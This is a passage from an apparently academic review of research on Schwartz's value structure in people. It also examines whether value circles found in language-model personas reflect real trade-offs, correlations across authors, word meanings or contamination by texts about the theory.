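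Few studies have examined value change in adults. *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood*, a systematic review of longitudinal research on Schwartz's values, found 19 publications covering 25 samples. In the Australian group, the values of people who had been through more upheaval, such as a bereavement, changed more overall (a correlation of 0.25), which suggests that the changes weren't all noise.

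Experiments can show whether changing one value affects the others. Bardi and colleagues describe a laboratory study in which Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues manipulated one value at a time. On average, values in the same higher-order group changed in the same direction, and values in the opposite group changed in the other direction. In another experiment by Maio and colleagues, cited by Daniel, Döring and Cieciuch, priming people with achievement made them less likely to volunteer. These results are averages over participants, but they come closer than any survey to showing that strengthening one value weakens another.

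Bardi and colleagues explain the pattern by the trouble that conflicting values cause. Suppose an employee has recently come to care more about both conformity and self-direction, and her boss asks her to do something she objects to. Whether she complies or refuses, she acts against one of these values. One such episode may change nothing, but after many she has a reason to give up one of the values. The conflict comes from what each value leads people to do, not from the meanings of the words. "Freedom" and "obedient", which measure these two values in the older survey, aren't antonyms.

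If this explanation is right, the values of people with incoherent profiles should change more than other people's. Daniel, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *Value incoherence precedes value change*, tested this on 7,126 children and adolescents in 13 longitudinal samples from six countries. They used unfolding to calculate each participant's misfit at the first survey, then measured how much that participant's values changed.

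The more incoherent profiles did change more. When Daniel, Bardi and colleagues compared each child with the map of the child's own sample, the pooled correlation between misfit and later change was between 0.29 and 0.40, depending on the measure of change. It was between 0.15 and 0.20 when they fixed the values at Schwartz's theoretical positions instead. They had expected such a difference, because a child may feel more pressure to fit the norms of his or her age group and culture than to fit a theory.

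These correlations could have causes other than inner conflict. A child who answers carelessly will have an incoherent profile and will also give different answers next time. Unusual answers also tend to move toward the average when measured again, which might help explain why misfit to the sample's own map predicted more change. The measures of change record how far a child's values moved, but not whether the profile became more coherent. Daniel, Döring and Cieciuch tracked coherence in 629 Polish children over two years. It rose among those who were 7 at the start and fell among those who were 10, a decline they attribute to the upheaval of approaching adolescence.

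### Shifts from one moment to the next

A person can also pursue different values at breakfast and at work while her lasting priorities stay the same. *Testing the circular structure and importance hierarchy of value states* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes value traits, which are a person's lasting priorities, from value states, which are how important each value is to what the person is doing at the moment. The standard questionnaires measure traits, but Schwartz explains the circle by what happens when people act, so states should show the conflicts more directly.

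*Personality traits and value preferences at different levels of their hierarchical structure* (Skimina, 2020) describes a study of 374 adults, mostly in their early twenties, who each received seven prompts a day for a week. At each prompt, participants wrote what they had been doing for the past 15 minutes, rated how important each of nine values was to them in doing it, and reported how much autonomy they felt. The study collected 13,873 reports, about 37 per person.

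The circle appeared only when people were acting by choice, as the theory predicts. Someone in a compulsory meeting hasn't chosen conformity over stimulation, so her ratings needn't show any conflict between the two. Value states also varied more within people than between them, so even a correlation pooled over all the reports would mostly reflect how values shift within a person, unlike a correlation from a one-off survey.

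The ranking of states differed substantially from the ranking of traits, which suggests that the situation affects what matters in the moment more than a person's general priorities do. Skimina gives praying as an example. People who practised religion more often tended to rate tradition higher as a general priority, but they didn't rate caring for those close to them any higher. But caring mattered more to people while they were praying than at other times, perhaps because they were praying for their families.

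Her results also qualify the claim that opposite values exclude each other, because some everyday activities expressed opposing values at once. The theory allows for this, since it claims only that pursuing one value often interferes with pursuing its opposite. A single act that serves both values is therefore no evidence against the circle, and there is little evidence for the circle in a single act that serves one value and harms the other.

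A week of reports is also too short to establish the structure of one participant's values. With 37 reports, a correlation for one person has a standard error of about 0.17, and splitting the reports into chosen and unchosen activities makes the error larger. The correlation between security and stimulation might be positive in some people and negative in others, as the correlation between fear and avoidance was in Fisher and colleagues' data. A circle that describes the combined reports of 374 people wouldn't show this variation.

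In *Between‐ and within‐person structures of value traits and value states*, Skimina, Cieciuch and Revelle (2021) repeated the measurements three times, five to seven weeks apart, in partly overlapping samples of 449, 293 and 218 adults. They argue that researchers have conflated four different structures, which correspond roughly to the following questions.

| | Between people | Within a person |
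|---|---|---|
| Value traits | Do people who care more than others about a value in general care less about its opposite? | Does a person rate neighbouring values alike and opposite values differently? |
| Value states | Do people whose activities serve a value more than other people's do serve its opposite less? | When a value matters more to a person than usual, does its opposite matter less? |

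All four structures were stable over the three rounds, and each matched Schwartz's circle to some degree. Skimina, Cieciuch and Revelle consider the within-person structure of value states the most accurate test of the theory, but most of the evidence for the circle comes from the between-person structure of value traits.

Psychologists thus have some independent support for inferring a typical person's conflicts from a survey of many people, most of it from repeated measurements and experiments. The support is imperfect, especially for individual values such as universalism and for individual people. It also depends on people having limited time and having to live with their earlier choices. The employee in Bardi and colleagues' example settles a recurring conflict over time. A language model can't do this from one conversation to the next once its training is over, but its training text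 includes a great deal of writing by people who have.

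## What a model can learn about values from text by many authors

The people who wrote a model's training text had to live with their choices, but the model gets only their documents, mostly with no record of which ones came from the same person. What it can learn about values depends on how much information about each person those documents preserve.

### Text as a mixture of authors

Suppose every document has one author, and let $p(a)$ be the share of documents that author $a$ wrote. The probability of a text $x$ is then an average over authors:

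$$p(x)=\sum_a p(a)\,p(x\mid a)$$

Statisticians call the combined distribution of many authors' text a mixture. If half the writers put security first and half put freedom first, a model that has learned the mixture will write documents of each kind about equally often, rather than writing like a single author who is lukewarm about both.

A model writes one word at a time, so what it needs is the probability of the next word $w$ after the text so far, $c$. By Bayes' rule,

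$$p(w\mid c)=\sum_a p(a\mid c)\,p(w\mid a,c),\qquad p(a\mid c)\propto p(a)\,p(c\mid a)$$

The weight $p(a\mid c)$ is the probability that author $a$ is writing, given the text so far, $c$. A model that predicts as well as possible has to behave as if it had worked out these weights, even though nobody labelled the authors.

Suppose preachers wrote half the documents and teenagers the other half. Suppose also that at some point in a sentence, the next word is "obey" 10% of the time if the writer is a preacher and 1% of the time if the writer is a teenager. A model that ignores who is writing should give "obey" a probability of 5.5%. If the text so far is nine times as likely to come from a preacher as from a teenager, the right figure is 9.1%. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. The better estimate lowers the average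 penalty for predicting whether "obey" comes next by about 3%. This gain is small, but the same guess about the author also helps predict many later words.

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, A, and a third believe a different set, B. The rest believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. Andreas generated 10,000 articles, each with ten statements by a single unlabeled author, and trained a small network on them.

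Of the articles the network then generated, 31% were consistent with an A author and 33% with a B author. The other 36% could only have come from an author who believes everything. A linear classifier identified the kind of author with 98% accuracy from the network's activations partway through an article. When Andreas set the starting activations to their average over A articles, the network produced A statements 89% of the time.

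Suppose A is praise of security and B is praise of freedom. Then only about half of the network's articles that praised security would also praise freedom, while all of the articles that didn't praise security would praise freedom. The two values would look opposed, even though no author gave up one for the other and a third of the authors hold both without difficulty.

Andreas concludes that the network as a whole isn't an agent, because the articles it writes contradict each other. The right activations, though, make it write like one particular kind of author. Andreas adds that we shouldn't expect a whole model to hold a belief about any proposition if it learned from people who disagree. Only the individual agents it models in context have beliefs. The same reasoning applies to values.

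Networks trained on real text also pick up information about authors. Andreas describes a network that Radford and colleagues trained on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. One of its neurons tracked whether a review was favourable with 92% accuracy, and fixing that neuron at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews. Andreas also discusses a study in which a model answered questions that people on the internet usually get wrong. It answered about 38% of them truthfully with an ordinary prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and under 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories.

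Models often infer the author only partially. In one GPT-3 sample, the narrator never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, yet she always made it for them as a child. No author with a consistent memory would write this. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but the mixture formula describes an ideal predictor, so how closely a given model matches it must be measured.

### Characters without a commitment

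Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, reach a similar view from the behaviour of chatbots. They describe the model as a simulator that can play any of the characters its training text makes plausible, rather than an actor who has studied one part in advance. At each point in a conversation, many characters still fit what has come before, and each new sentence rules some of them out. Shanahan and colleagues call this set of remaining characters a superposition, which corresponds roughly to the weights $p(a\mid c)$.

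Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions to illustrate that a conversational agent isn't playing one well-defined character that was fixed when the conversation began. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. The chatbot gives answers consistent with its earlier ones without having picked an object, and names something that fits at the end. If the user has the last answer regenerated, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. They point out that a chatbot could avoid this by writing down its choice in hidden notes. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) repeats the general point about character.

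Shanahan and colleagues go further and argue that the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own. The guessing game shows that no object was chosen in advance, but it doesn't establish this broader claim, because it wouldn't reveal a preference that all the characters shared. Their paper is also about models that have only been pretrained, and later training into an assistant may make one character much more likely than the rest.

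Regeneration does matter for measuring values. It is natural to treat repeated runs of one prompt as occasions in the life of one respondent. But if the prompt leaves open who is speaking, one run may continue as a cautious person and the next as a rebel. The law of total covariance then applies within a single prompt:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y\mid c)=\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y\mid a,c)\big]+\operatorname{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[X\mid a,c],\,\mathbb{E}[Y\mid a,c]\big)$$

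The averages are over the authors who still fit the prompt. The last term comes from differences between these authors, and it disappears only once the prompt has narrowed them to people with the same average values. A negative correlation between security and stimulation over 300 runs of a short prompt may therefore be a correlation across people.

### Inferring one value from another

Suppose a model has learned nothing about trade-offs and knows only how values correlate across people. Take two opposite values, $X$ and $Y$, each scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with correlation $\rho$. If the model predicts $Y$ as some multiple $b$ of $X$, its average squared error is

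$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-bX)^2\big]=1-2b\rho+b^2$$

which is smallest when $b=\rho$. So if the relation between the values is linear, the expected score on $Y$ of someone who scores $x$ on $X$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=x]=\rho\,x$$

With a correlation of −0.4 between power and universalism, a persona two standard deviations above average on power is expected to score 0.8 standard deviations below average on universalism. Given several paragraphs by a ruthlessly ambitious narrator, a model should therefore make the narrator fairly indifferent to strangers, because ambitious people tend to be. If scores are normally distributed, about 19% of people this high on power are still above average on universalism. A model that reproduced the whole distribution would include such people, but one that always predicted the expected score would not.

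The same rule gives the persona's expected scores on the other values. If values correlate across people in proportion to the cosine of the angle between them on the circle, a persona who is high on power is expected to score lower on values farther from power in either direction, and lowest on the value opposite it. This is the ideal profile in Gollan and Witte's measure of coherence, on which the model's persona would score 0.99, far above the 0.50 cutoff.

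Coherence within one conversation therefore doesn't show that an agent is trading one value for another. In the earlier example, Anna rated power and universalism (7,1), (8,2) and (9,3), and Ben rated them (1,7), (2,8) and (3,9). If a model learned from these ratings without the names and then read that someone rates power at 8, it would predict a 2 for universalism. That looks like a conflict between the two values, even though the two ratings rise together for both Anna and Ben.

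Now suppose the context has already established that the speaker is Anna, and that power matters to her more than usual today. The right prediction is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=x,\,a]=\mu_{Y,a}+\beta_w\,(x-\mu_{X,a})$$

where $\mu_{X,a}$ and $\mu_{Y,a}$ are her usual ratings and $\beta_w$ is how much $Y$ changes within a person when $X$ rises by one. For Anna, $\beta_w$ is +1, so a 9 for power means a 3 for universalism, which is higher than usual. Coherent answers from a persona depend mostly on $\rho$, while a trade-off is a negative $\beta_w$, and neither number determines the other.

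### How well models make such inferences

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this ability in *From Five Dimensions to Many*, using 816 Chinese adults' answers to ten questionnaires. They gave models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash one person's 20 answers about the Big Five personality traits and asked the models to predict that person's answers to the other nine questionnaires, which covered subjects such as anxiety, resilience and coping. After doing this for everyone, they compared the correlations in the predicted answers with those in the real ones.

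The two sets of correlations matched closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.92 for Gemini, but the model's were larger. The slope between them was 1.42, so a human correlation of 0.30 would become about 0.43. Every model tested exaggerated the correlations. Some models wrote out reasoning in which they first turned the 20 numbers into a short description, such as a person who is sensitive, prone to worry and rather pessimistic, and then answered as that person. Given only the description, a model did almost as well as with the numbers. This is a fairly literal case of inferring what the speaker is like, though the prompts had asked for it.

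Liu and colleagues attribute the exaggeration to models filtering out the noise in human answers. People answer carelessly or misread questions, which weakens the correlations between their answers. In support, they found that the correlations were slightly stronger among 309 more attentive participants than in the full sample, by a factor of 1.08. When they added random noise to a baseline model's predictions, the slope fell from 1.55 to 1.12.

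There is a simpler explanation, which covers more of the effect. A best guess leaves out whatever one can't predict, and that includes people's real quirks as well as their errors. If $\hat{Y}$ is the best linear prediction of a trait from several others, $r_j$ is the real correlation between the trait and input $j$, and $R$ is the correlation between $\hat{Y}$ and the real scores, then

$$\operatorname{corr}(X_j,\hat{Y})=\frac{r_j}{R}$$

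Since $R$ is below 1, the predicted scores always correlate more strongly with the inputs than the real scores do. If $R$ is 0.7, the correlations are 1.43 times as strong. With only one input, every prediction is a fixed multiple of that input, so even a real correlation of −0.1 becomes −1.

Results in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (Hsu, Chou and Chen, 2026) favour this explanation over noise alone. Hsu and colleagues took seven questionnaires that 272 Taiwanese students had filled in and used each in turn as the input. They tested versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. The smallest models weakened the human correlations, with slopes of about 0.5, and the largest exaggerated them, with a slope of 1.53. After correcting the human correlations for measurement error, Hsu and colleagues still found slopes between 1.19 and 1.39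 for models with 7 billion or more parameters. Liu and colleagues had found corrected slopes near 1, and Hsu and colleagues suggest that the different choice of inputs could explain the difference.

Neither study used Schwartz's values, but the same arithmetic applies to any traits. If simulated people show a sharper opposition between power and universalism than real people do, the model may only be giving best guesses, without necessarily having a stronger conflict between the two values itself.

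### The missing link between one person's texts

In ordinary pretraining, developers shuffle the documents and treat each one as independent. If Anna wrote about her promotion on Monday and about a refugee charity on Thursday, the model gets these as two unrelated texts. The collection resembles the six pairs of ratings without Anna's and Ben's names. Some information about which statements share an author survives when a document is long, such as a diary or a memoir, or when its author is named and wrote a great deal.

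Soni, H. Andrew Schwartz and colleagues (2023), in *Large Human Language Models*, argue that training should restore the link between texts and their authors. In their view, existing models treat documents from many people as if "a single universal author" had written them. This is compatible with the mixture account, because training doesn't identify who wrote each document, and a model that partly infers the author from the text has to start again with every document.

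Their alternative predicts each word from the earlier words in the document and also from everything the same person wrote before:

$$p(W_t\mid U_{1:t-1})=\prod_i p\big(w_{t,i}\mid w_{t,1:i-1},\,U_{1:t-1}\big)$$

where $W_t$ is a person's document number $t$, $w_{t,i}$ is its $i$-th word and $U_{1:t-1}$ stands for that person's earlier documents. In 2022 the group tried this on a version of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The model became better at predicting social media text and improved on four tasks, which were sentiment, stance, personality and age.

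In *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context*, Soni, Kunjadiya and colleagues (2026) asked whether a larger model, which has already seen text from so many people, still benefits from training on each person's texts together. They continued training Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 7 million blogs, books, reviews, tweets and forum posts by 117,656 people. They joined each person's texts, in chronological order where they knew it. As a control, they trained another copy on the same documents kept separate.

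Soni and colleagues then tested the models on eight tasks. Six are about a single document: guessing the star rating from a review of a film, business, book or electronic product, and judging the stance or sentiment of a tweet. The other two are guessing a blogger's occupation and age. In the comparison below, they left the models unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on the models' activations. The scores are F1, a measure of accuracy out of 100, except for age, which is scored by correlation with the true age.

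| Task | Original model, text alone | Trained on separate documents, text alone | Trained on linked documents, with the author's other texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 58.0 | 58.3 | 58.5 |
| Business reviews | 66.0 | 65.6 | 66.8 |
| Book reviews | 59.9 | 61.2 | 61.9 |
| Electronics reviews | 59.1 | 60.2 | 60.9 |
| Stance | 64.3 | 69.3 | 67.1 |
| Sentiment | 62.0 | 63.2 | 62.9 |
| Occupation | 47.5 | 50.6 | 54.7 |
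| Age | 0.826 | 0.835 | 0.858 |

Linking the documents helped on all eight tasks compared with the original model, but on only six compared with the control. The gains over the control on reviews were about one point or less. Some of the apparent benefit therefore came from the extra text. The clearest gains were for occupation and age, which are facts about the person.

Linking helped more when the researchers also adjusted the model for each task. Giving the original Llama an author's other texts during this step raised its score from 70.9 to 74.4 on business reviews and from 65.3 to 69.2 on books. It didn't help with stance or sentiment, where few tweets came with any history. Adding a person's earlier texts to the prompt of a chat version of Llama helped on three of the six document tasks and hurt on the other three. So a model can be given an author's history and still make little use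 of it.

None of these tasks measures trade-offs. Predicting that a reviewer who was strict last month will probably be strict today only requires recognising stable differences between people. But a model trained on linked documents could in principle learn the within-person relation too, by comparing what Anna writes this week with what she usually writes. To test this, researchers would have to hold the author's history fixed and check whether more emphasis on one value in a new document goes with less on its opposite.

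Both papers by Soni and colleagues use "ecological fallacy" to mean ignoring the dependence between texts by the same person, and the earlier paper cites Robinson for the term. Robinson described a different fallacy, and accounting for this dependence in training wouldn't justify treating a correlation across authors as a trade-off within one author.

### Four places a value circle could come from

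A model could have learned the circle from people weighing their values in writing. A woman might explain on a forum why she turned down a promotion to look after her father, or a judge might set out how much liberty to give up for public safety. A character in a novel might want both adventure and her family's approval, but be unable to have both. Each passage shows a conflict inside one mind, and a model has to learn which values people give up for others to predict such passages well. The person with the conflict need not be the author, since one novelist writes many characters. If the model learned the circle this way, a persona who comes to care more about achievement should put less weight on benevolence, even when the context has already settled everything else about that persona.

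Correlations across authors could produce the circle without any such passages, through the inference described above. If so, the pattern should depend on which personas a researcher includes and what the model has learned about each population. Rudnev and colleagues found that the correlations between neighbouring values are closer to zero in richer countries. A model that has learned how people vary should show the same difference between simulated Swedes and simulated people from a poorer country. Once a prompt describes a persona in enough detail, the model has nothing left to infer, and the remaining variation between runs needn't follow the circle.

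A model's value structure could also come from word meanings, whose influence psychologists have studied in human surveys. In *Predicting Survey Responses*, Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues (2014) calculated how similar in meaning the items were in widely used surveys of leadership, work motivation and work outcomes, without using anyone's answers. These similarities explained 60% to 86% of the variance in how real respondents' answers were patterned. *Culture Blind Leadership Research* explains that one answer can follow from another because of what the words mean. Someone who thinks today is Thursday will also think tomorrow is Friday. To a lesser degree, people who say they enjoy their jobs will also say they aren't looking for new ones.

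*What are we really measuring?* treats results like these as a serious problem for questionnaires, since a program with no psychological life can predict how people's answers will correlate. But good predictions from wording don't show that the correlations among people are merely verbal. *SEMbeddings* explains that personality researchers have long assumed that language encodes the ways people differ, so that words for traits that go together also occur together. It also notes that similarity of wording can't directly detect social, environmental or genetic reasons why two answers correlate. Meaning also depends on whose language one uses. In *Semantic algorithms can detect how media language shapes survey responses*, Arnulf, Larsen and Martinsen (2018) found that text from the business press best explained answers about leadership, while ordinary newspapers seemed to do best for motivation.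 So a circle based on word meanings partly reflects the population that used the words.

If word meanings fully explain the circle, a program that only compares sentences should produce it as well as a model that simulates people does. Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison for personality, and the chatbots reproduced the human correlations much better than a program that scored how related two items were. The study also estimated how much weight each of the Big Five traits had in the predictions. The weights in the chatbots' reasoning correlated at 0.98 with those from a regression on real answers, compared with 0.79 for the sentence-comparing program, so wording accounts for most of the pattern but not all of it.

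Hsu and colleagues tested whether traits that correlate in humans are also related in the networks' activations. For each of 16 traits, they found the direction in which activations shift when a persona scores high rather than low. In their best model, the similarities between these directions matched the human correlations at 0.66. Controlling for similar wording among the items lowered the match by less than 0.03 in every model they tested.

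Finally, the circle could come from texts about Schwartz's theory, including journal articles, textbooks and the questionnaires themselves. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four questionnaires, including a 40-item version of the PVQ. On average, the models supplied an item's missing keyword 39% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 79% of the time. When GPT-5 was asked to aim for a given score, it missed by 0.1 points per item, while random answers would miss by about 2. The models showed stronger signs of familiarity with the PVQ and a Big Five questionnaire than with the other two.

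Some of this may be comprehension rather than memory. The models almost always matched items to the right trait, but that doesn't require knowledge of Schwartz's work, since wanting to be rich is clearly related to power. When asked to recite an item from its number, the average model produced something no closer to the real wording than a definition of the trait would be. And a model that has learned the questionnaire might not use that knowledge when it answers. Still, Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, is right to list contamination among the threats to such measurements, because a model that recognises the test could produce the expected pattern without having anything for the test to measure. A circle produced by contamination should look like the textbook one even where people's answers depart from it, and it should be clearest on the published items.

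The four sources differ most in what they predict when a researcher changes the conditions.

| Source of the circle | One value becomes more important to a fully described persona | The mix of personas changes | Everyday decisions replace the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| People weighing their values in writing | The opposite value loses weight | Same trade-off within each persona | Pattern remains |
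| Correlations across authors | No systematic effect on the opposite value | Correlations change | Pattern remains across personas |
| Word meanings | Answers to items with contrasting wording change | Little change | Pattern weakens |
| Texts about the theory | Answers move toward the textbook pattern | Little change | Pattern weakens |

These predictions assume a single source, but a large model has probably learned from all four. The test in the first column of predictions is also hard to carry out cleanly. Telling a model that a retired farmer has lately come to care more about power describes a change within him, but it also gives evidence about what he was like all along. A model that has learned only correlations across people could use that evidence to portray him as less concerned about strangers. The more the prompt has already established about him, the less the model can infer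 from the new statement, so researchers could check whether the effect shrinks as they add detail.

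## Value circles found across simulated people

Most experiments that have produced a value circle from a language model used much less detailed prompts than that test would need. The prompt often contains one phrase about the person the model should answer as, and the circle appears once researchers combine the answers of hundreds of these simulated people.

### One questionnaire and five kinds of prompt

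In *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, Naama Rozen and colleagues gave six models the 57-item questionnaire with five kinds of prompt. The preprint reports 300 runs per model, but the published version reports 300 runs per model for each kind of prompt, or 1,500 per model. The researchers used two temperature settings throughout. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word. At 0 it always picks the most likely word, and at 0.7 it sometimes picks others.

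The basic prompt contained only the questionnaire's instructions. The other four each added a line about who should answer. One gave a title and surname, one gave an age, gender, occupation and hobby, one gave a short character sketch that the model had written earlier, and one gave a value that the person holds. Rozen and colleagues took the phrases for these values, such as "obeying all rules and laws", from a different questionnaire, with one phrase for each of the nineteen values and another for animal welfare.

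For each kind of prompt, they correlated the nineteen values across runs, made an MDS map, and used Procrustes rotation to fit it to a map based on Schwartz and Cieciuch's data from 53,472 people. The table gives the misfit (the sum of squared distances left after the fit), first at temperature 0 and then at 0.7.

| Model | Basic | Stated value | Demographics | Character sketch | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
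| GPT-4 | 0.92 / 0.88 | 0.23 / 0.22 | 0.53 / 0.74 | 0.25 / 0.22 | 0.32 / 0.28 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.87 / 0.69 | 0.11 / 0.11 | 0.42 / 0.75 | 0.39 / 0.28 | 0.71 / 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 / 0.57 | 0.18 / 0.16 | 0.47 / 0.47 | 0.58 / 0.58 | 0.60 / 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.61 / 0.44 | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.29 / 0.22 | 0.37 / 0.40 | 0.45 / 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.42 / 0.82 | 0.10 / 0.11 | 0.19 / 0.16 | 0.39 / 0.32 | 0.23 / 0.12 |
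| Gemma 2 27B | – / 0.64 | 0.16 / 0.17 | – / 0.15 | 0.31 / 0.25 | 0.23 / 0.19 |

The misfit seems to run from 0 for identical maps to 1 for maps with nothing in common. Rozen and colleagues report correlations of 0.87 to 0.95 between the human map and the maps from stated values, which match $\sqrt{1-\text{misfit}}$ for the scores in that column. The misfit between $n$ randomly scattered points and a given map averages roughly $1-1.5/(n-1)$, or 0.92 for nineteen points. GPT-4's map with the basic prompt therefore fits the human map about as well as an unrelated map would.

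GPT-4 may still have a value structure despite this result. At temperature 0, a model gives nearly the same answers to a fixed prompt every time, and correlations depend on answers differing between runs. Gemma 2 27B gave some values exactly the same score on every run, so the correlations for those values are undefined and the table has a gap. (The other gap exists because the model's answers to the demographic prompt were unusable.) The method would also produce a meaningless map for an agent with perfectly steady values. It is least able to measure a value structure with the basic prompt, which comes closest to asking the model about itself.

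Rozen and colleagues have other reasons to distrust GPT-4's answers to the basic prompt. Of the nineteen values, it ranked obeying rules first, which people rank sixteenth, and caring for close others eighteenth, which people rank first. In the preprint of *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, they conclude that these models can't be treated as individuals with coherent priorities.

Stating a value gave the lowest misfit in most cases. At temperature 0.7, however, Gemma 2 27B did slightly better with demographic details (0.15 against 0.17), GPT-4 did equally well with its own character sketches, and Gemma 2 9B did almost as well with names alone (0.12 against 0.11). A title and a surname don't state any value, so with names alone the differences between people have to come from the model.

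The results with names are erratic. Rozen and colleagues also gave the two Llama models the questions one at a time. At temperature 0.7, the misfit with names rose from 0.44 to 0.69 for the larger model and fell from 0.57 to 0.37 for the smaller one. With stated values, neither model's misfit changed by more than 0.04. Names may produce too little variation. At temperature 0, GPT-4 gave six of the nineteen values identical average scores, presumably because it gave all six the highest rating whichever person it was simulating.

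### Correlations across sessions

Rozen and colleagues asked whether a model resembles a single person within one conversation. In their preprint, they describe the human benchmark as "how are different values within an individual correlated", and in the published version they also refer to values that correlate or conflict within individuals.

But each session yields only one row of scores, so the correlations are calculated across sessions. Each term of the sum pairs two scores from the same session, so the result depends on which scores occur together within sessions. It is still a between-person correlation, with sessions in place of people.

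The human map is also based on correlations between people, so comparing the two is reasonable. However, the 300 runs probably contain only about forty different sets of answers, because they used twenty phrases and two wordings of the questionnaire (male and female) at temperature 0.

### How the prompts produce the circle

A simplified version of the experiment shows where the circle comes from. Suppose we run a model four times, each time telling it to answer as someone who prizes a different one of the four higher-order groups of values. In each run, the model scores that group 1, the opposite group −1 and the two groups in between 0.

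| The persona prizes | Openness | Self-enhancement | Conservation | Self-transcendence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Self-enhancement | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Conservation | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Self-transcendence | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The columns for openness and conservation correlate at −1, as do those for self-enhancement and self-transcendence. Every pair of neighbouring groups correlates at 0. Multidimensional scaling would place the four groups at the corners of a square in the right order, although each persona answered only once and never changed its priorities.

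The same thing happens with any number of values. Let value $j$ lie at angle $\theta_j$ on the circle, and let the prompt state the value at angle $\varphi$. Suppose the persona's score on value $j$ is

$$x_j(\varphi)=m_j+A\cos(\theta_j-\varphi)$$

where $m_j$ is the model's usual score for that value and $A$ is how strongly the prompt affects the scores. If the prompts are spread evenly round the circle, the cosine averages zero over them, and the covariance of two values is

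$$\operatorname{Cov}(x_i,x_j)=A^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\cos(\theta_i-\varphi)\cos(\theta_j-\varphi)\big]=\frac{A^2}{2}\cos(\theta_i-\theta_j)$$

This follows because the product of the two cosines equals half of $\cos(\theta_i-\theta_j)+\cos(\theta_i+\theta_j-2\varphi)$, and the part with $\varphi$ in it averages zero. Each value has variance $A^2/2$, so the correlation is

$$r_{ij}=\cos(\theta_i-\theta_j)$$

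The correlations do not depend on the usual scores $m_j$, so a model whose personas all rate benevolence far above power gets the same circle as a model whose usual scores are all equal. Random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each score would divide all the correlations between different values by $1+2\sigma^2/A^2$, which would not change their ranking.

Rozen and colleagues found almost exactly the profile that this derivation assumes. They aligned the answers to all nineteen value prompts so that the stated value came first, then averaged them. The stated value scored highest, its neighbours came next, and the scores fell along a sine curve toward the far side of the circle, much like the human profiles that Gollan and Witte's method is used to find. Rozen and colleagues correctly give this as the reason why stating a value reproduces the human correlations. But the map isn't a second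 finding, because it follows from the profile and the even spacing of the prompts around the circle.

The one exception was Gemma 2 9B, whose average profile didn't follow a sine curve. Its misfit with stated values was nonetheless among the lowest, at 0.10 and 0.11. The derivation can explain this too. Any symmetrical profile is a sum of cosines with different numbers of peaks, and if their sizes are $a_1, a_2, \dots$, the correlation between values an angle $\Delta$ apart is

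$$r(\Delta)=\frac{a_1^2\cos\Delta+a_2^2\cos 2\Delta+\dots}{a_1^2+a_2^2+\dots}$$

Squaring shrinks the smaller terms relative to the larger ones. If the second term is 30% as large as the first, it accounts for only 8% of the correlation, so the map can look much more circular than the profiles behind it.

The profile is informative because the experiment could have come out differently. If a model had raised only the stated value and left the other eighteen unchanged, every pair of values would correlate at −1/18, or about −0.06, and the map would show no order.

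### The values that the prompts left out

Rozen and colleagues regard this as perhaps their most striking result. No prompt specified how to answer about more than one value, yet the answers about the other values shifted as Schwartz's theory predicts. They take this to suggest that the models have a "deeper, implicit understanding of human value structures", which they think could come from pretraining or later training. They note that people tend to resolve their value conflicts over time, whereas a text may present both sides of one. Earlier studies of values in texts didn't necessarily find Schwartz's pattern. They suggest that language models may detect it better because they use context, while the earlier methods relied mostly on individual words.

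The shifts near the stated value are the least surprising. Many neighbours among the nineteen values were a single value in the original list of ten. For example, one kind of benevolence is described as caring for those who are close, and another as being a dependable friend and relative. A model that captures the meaning of the first phrase will give high scores to items about the second, even if it has not learned how values conflict. The stated value's own score is even easier to explain, because the questionnaire contains an item about taking care of people one is close to.

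A persona who obeys all rules and laws also scores low on excitement, which the phrase doesn't mention. But similarity of meaning might explain that too. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* reports that embeddings of the 57 items, made without respondents or personas, recover Schwartz's dimensions about as well as human answers do, although the method had difficulty with negative correlations between opposite values. A program that compares the stated phrase with each item might therefore produce a profile in which scores fall with distance from the stated value, and this would be a useful baseline for the models' profiles.

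In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) partly test how much the prompt's wording contributes. Their prompts describe each value in detail. The prompt for power, for example, adds that the person values social status, prestige and control over people and resources. They asked each persona yes-or-no questions about politics, religion, ethics and personality, and recorded how often it agreed with each type of statement. Personas who prized conservation tended to agree with the types of statement that those who prized openness disagreed with, and the same was true of the other pair of opposing values.

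These correlations are calculated across types of statement, so they compare how two personas answer and don't depend on which personas make up a population. When Yehudai and colleagues used only the names of the values, only part of the expected pattern appeared. Some of the coherence therefore came from the descriptions, which are based on Schwartz's definitions and overlap for neighbouring values. The descriptions of universalism and benevolence, for example, both mention people's welfare. A bare word such as "security" may also have been too ambiguous, in which case the descriptions only helped bring out a pattern the models had already learned.

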